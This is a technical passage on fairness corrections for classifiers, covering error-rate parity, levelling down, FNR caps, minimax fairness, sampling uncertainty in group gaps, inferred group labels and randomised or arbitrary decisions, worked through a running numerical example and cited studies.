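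One of their tests used a neural network on the Adult data, with race as the sensitive attribute. The exponentiated-gradient reduction lowered the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps from 5 points to 2, for a loss of about 2 points of accuracy. The extremes grew sharply:

| Largest disadvantage expected in 2,000 cases | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.16 | 0.47 |
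| After the reduction | 0.95 | 0.81 |

A value of 0.95 means that some white person would be 95 percentage points more likely to get a favourable label if the record listed them as Black.

The running example shows how this can happen. Under the uncorrected rule, a person who scores 0.4 gets a negative label in either group. At exact FNR parity, the same person has an 80% chance of a positive label in B and none in A. Group parity often requires treating people near the threshold unequally, so we should expect large values. Part of the increase may also come from the form of the output. The original network gives a graded score, whereas the reduction gives a yes or no, and Monjezi and colleagues averaged these over 100 draws. If a graded score moves from 0.45 to 0.55, the decision reverses but the measured change is only 0.1.

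Across 40 combinations of task and model, the study compared the two groups' extremes before and after applying four correction methods, including the reduction. The difference between the extremes grew in 35% of cases, while average fairness stayed the same or improved in 63%. The reduction alone narrowed the average gap in 19 of the 40 combinations and the difference in extremes in 15. But this measure is also a gap, so, like FNR parity, it can improve when both groups do worse. In the Adult example, both groups' expected extremes became far worse, yet the difference between them shrank from 0.13 to 0.07.

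### Whether error rates should be equal at all

Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection goes beyond levelling down, because on their view parity also leaves the group it is supposed to help worse off. If scores are accurate and the penalties for mistakes are the same for everyone, a single threshold already gives each group its lowest possible loss, so a correction can only add to it. In the running example with equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, FNR parity raises B's error rate from 25% to 29.8% and leaves A's at 22%. When false positives are penalised 1.2 times as heavily as false negatives, the parity rule with the lowest total loss adds 24 units of loss in A and 16 in B.

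To equalise error rates in pretrial detention, a court may have to detain low-risk defendants from one group and release high-risk defendants from another. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so much of the harm from a mistaken release falls on the defendant's own community. In lending, a mistaken approval can similarly harm the borrower, who pays fees after defaulting and finds it harder to get credit later.

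Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. The estimates can take group membership into account. In the COMPAS data, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so one cut-off on the raw score would treat women too harshly. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men.

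The argument depends on penalties being equal across groups, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that they aren't always. Detaining Black defendants may do more social harm than detaining white ones, and a bank might use different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Such reasons can justify separate thresholds, but those thresholds would equalise error rates only by coincidence. In the running example, anyone who defends equal error rates by appealing to unequal harms would have to explain why a missed case in B should count 2.2 times as much as one in A.

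Hardt and colleagues argue that parity shifts the burden of poor prediction from the worse-served group to the decision maker, who can respond by improving the model. The lender in their credit study, for example, could recover some of its lost profit this way. This defence of parity is strongest when the added errors hurt the decision maker. A lender loses money on each default, but if a hospital reaches parity by missing 120 more sick patients in group A, the harm falls on those patients. The incentive is also useless if nobody can predict the outcome any better. None of the experiments on benchmarks or patient records tested whether a parity rule led anyone to build a better model.

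Mittelstadt and colleagues make a more modest defence of error rates, as useful for diagnosis even if they make a poor target. They see a gap as a helpful warning, but argue that choosing a model because it closes the gap invites levelling down. A 26-point difference in missed cases is still a good reason to check whether the data on group B are worse, although Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt even the diagnostic use of error rates because of infra-marginality.

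### Capping each group's rate

A designer who cares about missed cases can limit them directly. The task is then to choose the classifier h that solves

minimise error(h) subject to FNR_g(h) ≤ γ, for every group g

where γ is the highest acceptable false-negative rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose constraints of this kind under the name "minimum rate constraints". A minimum true-positive rate of 70% is the same as an FNR cap of 30%.

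Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give a training algorithm for such caps that resembles the exponentiated-gradient reduction. Each group has a multiplier λ_g, which rises while the group's rate is above the cap and otherwise falls, but never below zero. With n training cases, of which n_g are true positives in group g, each of those positives has the weight

1/n + λ_g/n_g

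Under a cap, the weight can't fall below its ordinary value of 1/n, so missing someone never improves the learner's objective, whereas exact parity sometimes requires the reduction to train on true positives in A as if they were negatives.

For groups A and B, with separate thresholds and equal penalties, caps give these results:

| Cap on FNR | FNR in A | FNR in B | Missed cases | False positives | Overall error rate |
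|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 43.2% | 260 | 210 | 23.5% |
| 30% | 17.2% | 30% | 211 | 284 | 24.7% |
| 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 164 | 354 | 25.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 95 | 480 | 28.8% |

A cap of 17.2% produces the same classifier as FNR parity. If false positives are weighted 1.2 times as heavily, the cap still produces that classifier, but parity produces the rule that misses 360 cases.

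A related approach, minimax fairness, minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over h the largest error_g(h) across all groups g

Minimax can't be used on the FNR alone, because labelling everyone positive brings every group's FNR to zero. Diana and colleagues therefore apply it to overall error. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, the minimax model had error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%. When they used the reduction to equalise overall error instead, every group's error rate was 38% or 39%. Equalising made them all worse off, although these figures come from the training data and measure overall error rather than missed cases. In the running example, minimax would change nothing because B's error of 25% is already the lowest its scores allow. The model would still miss 43.2% of B's true cases. Minimax also doesn't reliably protect individuals,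 because in Monjezi and colleagues' tests it widened the difference between the groups' extremes in 30% of cases.

Caps also raise overall error, and the increase grows quickly as they tighten. In another COMPAS experiment by Diana and colleagues, the model with the lowest overall error had a false-positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% raised overall error to 39%, and capping it at zero raised overall error to 44%. If a group's scores carry no information, an FNR cap of 10% forces the classifier to label 90% of its members positive, so the group with the worst predictions gets the most false alarms. Someone also has to choose the cap, γ, and so decide how many missed cases are acceptable. A loose cap leaves much of the inequality in place. At 30%, the model still misses true cases in B at nearly twice the rate in A, and the cap puts no further pressure on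 the designer to find out why.

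## Tests on new data, small groups and missing group labels

Parity constraints and FNR caps apply to error rates measured in a sample. The rates will differ among new people, so a gap that a method closed on the fitting data can reopen.

### How precisely a sample measures a gap

Only people who are truly positive count towards a group's FNR. If there are n of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate, is

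standard error = √(FNR × (1 − FNR) / n)

If a group has 50 positives and a measured FNR of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the true FNR could plausibly lie between about 9% and 31%. If 5% of the group are positive, getting 50 positives takes about 1,000 members, and halving the standard error takes about 4,000. The measured gap between two groups' FNRs is even less certain, because it combines the chance errors in both.

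Suppose the 2,000 people in the running example are a random sample from a larger population. The threshold optimiser closes the gap exactly in the sample but typically leaves a gap of about two points, in either direction, in the population.

The choice between raising B's rate and lowering A's is much less stable, because both add almost the same number of errors. The number of positives among B's 300 people at 0.4 typically varies by about eight by chance, and two fewer would make the optimiser switch to lowering A's rate, which misses more than twice as many true cases.

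### The guarantee for the exponentiated-gradient reduction

Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for new data that takes sampling error into account. With high probability, and if the algorithm runs for long enough, the final mix satisfies

overall error ≤ lowest error possible under the constraints + Õ(1/√n)

|TPR_g − TPR| ≤ c + Õ(1/√n_g), for every group g

Here n is the number of training cases and n_g is the number of positives in group g. The symbol Õ means "of this order" and omits constants that depend on how flexible the base learner is and how much certainty the designer wants. Under equalised odds, the same limit applies to the false-positive rate, except that n_g counts the group's negatives instead of its positives.

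Overall error therefore becomes reliable with much less data than the parity constraint does. In a dataset of 100,000 cases with 50 positives in a rare group, ignoring constants, the term for that group's rate is about 45 times the term for overall error. More data about everyone else barely improves the estimate of that rate. An analyst may find that overall error is the same on new data as in training and wrongly assume that the gap in error rates between groups is too.

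The guarantee also requires a training slack large enough to cover the sampling error. For FNR parity, the slack for each group must exceed c + 2/√n_g + 2/√n₊, where n_g is the number of positives in group g and n₊ is the number in all groups. For a group with 50 positives, 2/√n_g alone is 28 points. In the running example, the last two terms add up to 16.9 points for B and 14.8 for A. The uncorrected classifier's true-positive rates are only 15.9 points from the average for B and 10.1 for A, so it would already satisfy the constraints and the method would not correct it.

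The theorem shows how uncertainty depends on group size, but it is too conservative for setting the slack. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used the same slack for every group. The original theory of the threshold optimiser has no such guarantee, because it assumes the true rates are known. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019), which studies the optimiser when group labels are unreliable, also assumes this.

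### Thresholds fitted to small patient groups

Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) tested separate thresholds on hospital and cancer records in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*. In one task, a neural network trained on 14,681 records predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Of the patients in the training records, 13.5% died. The researchers compared one threshold for everybody with a separate threshold for each race or age group, choosing both kinds on validation data.

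For large groups, such as middle-aged patients, the precision and the true-positive rate changed by less than 10 points. For smaller groups, such as patients under 30, separate thresholds gave worse results on the test data. Afrose and colleagues think overfitting is the likely reason. Some groups had only a couple of hundred patients in the validation data, which means about 27 deaths at the average death rate.

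Separate thresholds identified at most 38% of the Black patients who died and at most 33% of the patients under 30 who died, compared with 50% and at least 51% under the shared threshold. These upper limits follow from the results of Afrose and colleagues' own method, which retrains the network with extra copies of the records of patients in a group who died. Its true-positive rate was 163% higher than that of separate thresholds for Black patients and 200% higher for patients under 30, and no true-positive rate can exceed 100%.

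Overfitting may not explain all of this. Afrose and colleagues chose the thresholds for F1 and balanced accuracy, not for parity, and a threshold that maximises F1 may produce more misses but fewer false alarms. Their results are a reason for caution when fitting thresholds to small groups, but the study didn't test a parity correction.

### Constraints that hold only in training

Retraining a model gives it many more ways to fit the sample than choosing one or two thresholds per group does. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Blond men are rare in these data. In one experiment, the equalised-odds gap differed between training and test data by more than ten times as much as the classification error did.

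FIFA changes the loss that the model minimises in training. The model has to score the correct label above the wrong one by a margin:

margin = C/ñ^(1/4) + δ

Here ñ is the number of training examples with that label, reduced if some group has few of them. The designer tunes C and δ, and δ is zero for the larger group. Rare combinations of group and label therefore get larger margins. This keeps the decision boundary further from their few training examples, so similar new cases are less likely to fall on the wrong side.

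Deng and colleagues added this loss to the reduction under equalised odds. They used the grid-search version for the photographs and the exponentiated-gradient version, with logistic regression, for two tabular datasets. The table shows the results at the tightest tolerance. The violation is the sum of the gaps in the two error rates, in percentage points. The balanced error is the average of the FNR and the FPR, calculated here from the published figures.

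| Data | Loss | Violation, training data | Violation, test data | Balanced error, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard | 6.7 | 20.3 | 7.7% |
| CelebA | FIFA | 5.3 | 2.8 | 10.7% |
| Adult | Standard | 6.8 | 6.7 | 21.9% |
| Adult | FIFA | 7.9 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| Dutch census | Standard | 3.8 | 4.4 | 22.0% |
| Dutch census | FIFA | 3.7 | 4.4 | 22.0% |

With the standard loss, the violation on the photographs tripled between training and test data. FIFA prevented this, but its balanced error was three points higher. The standard loss had lower error partly because it didn't achieve parity on new data. On the two tabular datasets, the violation with the standard loss was nearly the same in training and testing, so FIFA had little to correct.

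The test figures are probably too favourable, because Deng and colleagues reported the settings that did best on the test data, and FIFA has more settings to try. On Adult, FIFA's fairness violation is five points lower on the test data than on the training data, which looks like luck. The CelebA result is more reliable, since 20 further runs with the chosen settings also favoured FIFA.

### An audit that counts every run

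An average over many runs can hide failures, and a hospital uses the model from only one run. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, therefore counted how often a correction narrowed the gap on held-out data. They simulated 16 diseases three times each, for a total of 48 runs of 12,000 synthetic patients each, and used type of health insurance as the sensitive attribute.

In each run, group thresholds were chosen on 15% of the patients and tested on another 15%. They were set to make the larger of the FNR and FPR gaps as small as possible while keeping accuracy at at least 96% of its original level. The gap narrowed in all 48 runs, on average from 51 points to 22. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group narrowed the gap in only 19 runs and widened it in 28, even though it usually made the scores better calibrated.

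Roy and colleagues report that the thresholds did not reduce AUC. But AUC depends only on the scores, which thresholds don't change, so it doesn't measure the correction's effect on overall error. The accuracy limit is more informative because it bounds the increase in error. If a model is right 80% of the time, the limit allows accuracy to fall to 76.8%, which would raise overall error by 3.2 points.

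Chance may account for much of the remaining 22-point gap. Roy and colleagues estimate the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of positives in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate, which they set at 30%. By this formula, detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,300 positives in each group. The next table gives the average gaps before correction for four attributes.

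| Attribute | Gap | Positives in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Insurance | 51 points | 39 | 29 points | 16 of 16 |

The age gap was not significant for any disease, but the test could easily have missed a gap twice as large. The race gap was often significant even though the smallest group was very small, perhaps because the widest differences were between larger groups or in false-positive rates. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the number of positives and the minimum detectable gap next to every measured gap. Those figures would have helped readers of the Welsh hospital study, where one group's false-negative rate depended on about nine long stays.

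A gap can also reopen after deployment, when patients or record-keeping change. Roy and colleagues simulated this by making the models miss more cases among patients with Medicaid or no insurance. A monitor that checked the gap in batches of 1,200 patients detected 40 of the 48 changes, after an average delay of 3,000 patients. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in runs with the same random seed, so an alarm level that suits one population may not suit another.

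### Guessed group labels

Many organisations don't record race or sex, and some infer it from names, addresses or online posts. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (Wang and Singh, 2025) tests how well six correction methods work with inferred labels. In one experiment, a random forest predicted the party of 736 American politicians from their tweets. Three other models inferred each politician's gender, with balanced accuracies between 72% and 77%.

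Wang and Singh measured disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' shares of positive predictions, where 1 means equal shares. The ratio doesn't depend on the true labels, so it can't show whether the methods equalised miss rates.

| Method | Ratio with true gender | Ratio with inferred gender |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Exponentiated-gradient reduction | 0.89 | 0.72–0.73 |
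| Threshold optimiser | 0.94 | 0.70–0.71 |

The threshold optimiser came closer to equality than the reduction when both used true group labels. The reduction was slightly ahead with inferred labels, but the test data contained only about 147 politicians, so a difference this small means little. Both methods still did much better than no correction, and balanced accuracy stayed within two points of the original 84%.

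In further tests on COMPAS and credit card records, Wang and Singh switched the group labels of randomly chosen people. The optimiser gave the most equal shares when more than 90% of the labels were right, but the six methods were about equally good when only 70% to 80% were right. The optimiser is more sensitive to wrong labels because it uses the labels twice, first to choose the thresholds and then to decide which threshold applies to each person.

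The effect on missed cases can be much worse. Suppose a random 20% of each group in the running example has the other group's label, and the threshold optimiser has only these labels for fitting and for decisions.

| Rule | Gap by inferred group | True gap | FNR in A | FNR in B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 15.1 points | 26.0 points | 17.2% | 43.2% | 23.5% |
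| Parity with the lowest error | 0 | 19.2 points | 28.5% | 47.6% | 24.9% |
| Parity by finding more cases in inferred B | 0 | 13.1 points | 15.7% | 28.8% | 25.1% |

The inferred labels hide much of the gap from the start, because each inferred group contains people from both true groups. They also change which parity rule adds the fewest errors. The optimiser now rejects about two-thirds of the people in inferred group A who score 0.6, and some of them belong to B. An audit with the same labels would show perfect parity, although the true gap is still 19 points and the model misses more cases in both groups than before. The other parity rule halves the true gap and adds only 0.2 points more to the overall error.

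### Decisions that depend on a draw

Even with correct labels and unlimited data, both methods may decide some cases by chance, because fixed thresholds or single models often can't match the groups' error rates exactly. In the running example, each of the 300 people in B who score 0.4 has an 80% chance of a positive label. On average, 24 of the 120 true cases among them get a negative label only because of this randomness. If the operator ran the program again, about 96 of the 300 would get a different label.

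Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) show in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that equalising odds with a finer score can produce strange results. They used the same 2003 credit data as Hardt and colleagues, with scores rescaled from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although those scoring 25 were 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant scoring 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one scoring 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which the rule gave to no white applicant.

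Their solution replaces the fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. The white applicant who scored 49.5 is then between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scored 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the groups' error rates stayed almost exactly equal. The decisions are still random, however, and smoothing can't help B's 300 people because they all have the same score.

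A designer can also remove chance altogether by accepting a gap:

| Rule | FNR gap | Missed cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw at 0.4 in B | 0 | 164 | 25.9% |
| Everyone in B at 0.4 accepted | 6.4 points in B's favour | 140 | 26.5% |
| Thresholds of 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B | 5.3 points in A's favour | 380 | 25.5% |

The third rule has the lowest error and the smaller gap of the two fixed rules, but it misses far more cases. For a screening test, the second rule would usually be better.

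Another option keeps the probabilities but replaces the random draw with a fixed calculation on each person's record, so that the same record always gets the same label. The groups' rates stay about the same, but a trivial difference between two records can still reverse the decision. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier method for making random classifiers deterministic that typically gave similar people very different predictions, and looks for one that gives them similar predictions.

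With the exponentiated-gradient reduction, a designer can keep a single model from the final mix. Agarwal and colleagues point out that every model in the ideal mix has the same total of error and violations, weighted by the final multipliers. The gaps between groups can still differ widely from model to model, as with the 26 and 6.4 points of the two models in the running example. A majority vote has the same problem, because in the mix of 51% and 49% that Fairlearn's linear program finds, it would always follow the uncorrected model and restore the full 26-point gap.

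### When retrained models disagree

A model's decision can also be arbitrary without random draws, if a slightly different training sample would have reversed it. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures this with self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples give a person the same label. Self-consistency is 1 when the models always give the same label and 0.5 when they are evenly split. Across 101 random forests trained on resampled COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5.

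Cooper and colleagues then let the 101 models vote and withheld a prediction from anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. In a second version, each of the 101 votes came from an average of many models, so the votes agreed more often and fewer people went without a prediction. The table shows their reported FNRs for the Adult data and for 244,107 mortgage applications in New York. The rates after voting cover only people who received a prediction.

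| Data and models | FNR, first group | FNR, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (women, men): single models | 5.3% | 11.6% | 6.3 points |
| Adult: vote | 3.5% | 7.6% | 4.1 points |
| Adult: vote of averaged models | 4.9% | 10.7% | 5.8 points |
| Mortgages (Hispanic, non-Hispanic): single models | 10.1% | 9.4% | 0.7 points |
| Mortgages: vote | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.1 points |
| Mortgages: vote of averaged models | 8.0% | 5.8% | 2.2 points |

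Voting lowered the FNR in every group but narrowed the gap between groups only on Adult. On the mortgage data, the FNR fell more for non-Hispanic applicants, so the small gap widened.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmark gaps nearly disappear after accounting for arbitrariness, with Adult as one of two exceptions, but this seems too strong. Jiang and Dobriban also averaged their results, over 50 random splits, and still found a 27-point FNR gap on COMPAS. Stable models can have gaps too, since the one between A and B comes from a fixed, calibrated score. However, the group error rates of Cooper and colleagues' models varied widely between training samples, so a study that trains only a few models can easily mistake chance for a gap or an improvement.

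Withholding predictions lowers the error rate among the people who receive one, but it leaves many people without. On Adult, single models had an error rate of 17%. The voting models had an error rate of 8% on the people for whom they made a prediction, but it would have been close to 40% on the rest. These figures imply that roughly a quarter of the people received no prediction. Men went without one more often than women. On COMPAS, almost half of the people would have received none.

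Sending people to a human reviewer when random draws disagree can also make a gap seem to disappear, because the error rates then leave out the people who cause it. In the running example, two draws at exact parity agree on a person in B with a score of 0.4 only 68% of the time, so a rule requiring 75% agreement would send all 300 such people to a reviewer. Among everyone else, the FNR is 17.2% in A and 16.0% in B, and the overall error falls to 20.6%. These figures exclude the reviewer's mistakes, including any of the 120 true cases among the 300 that the reviewer misses.
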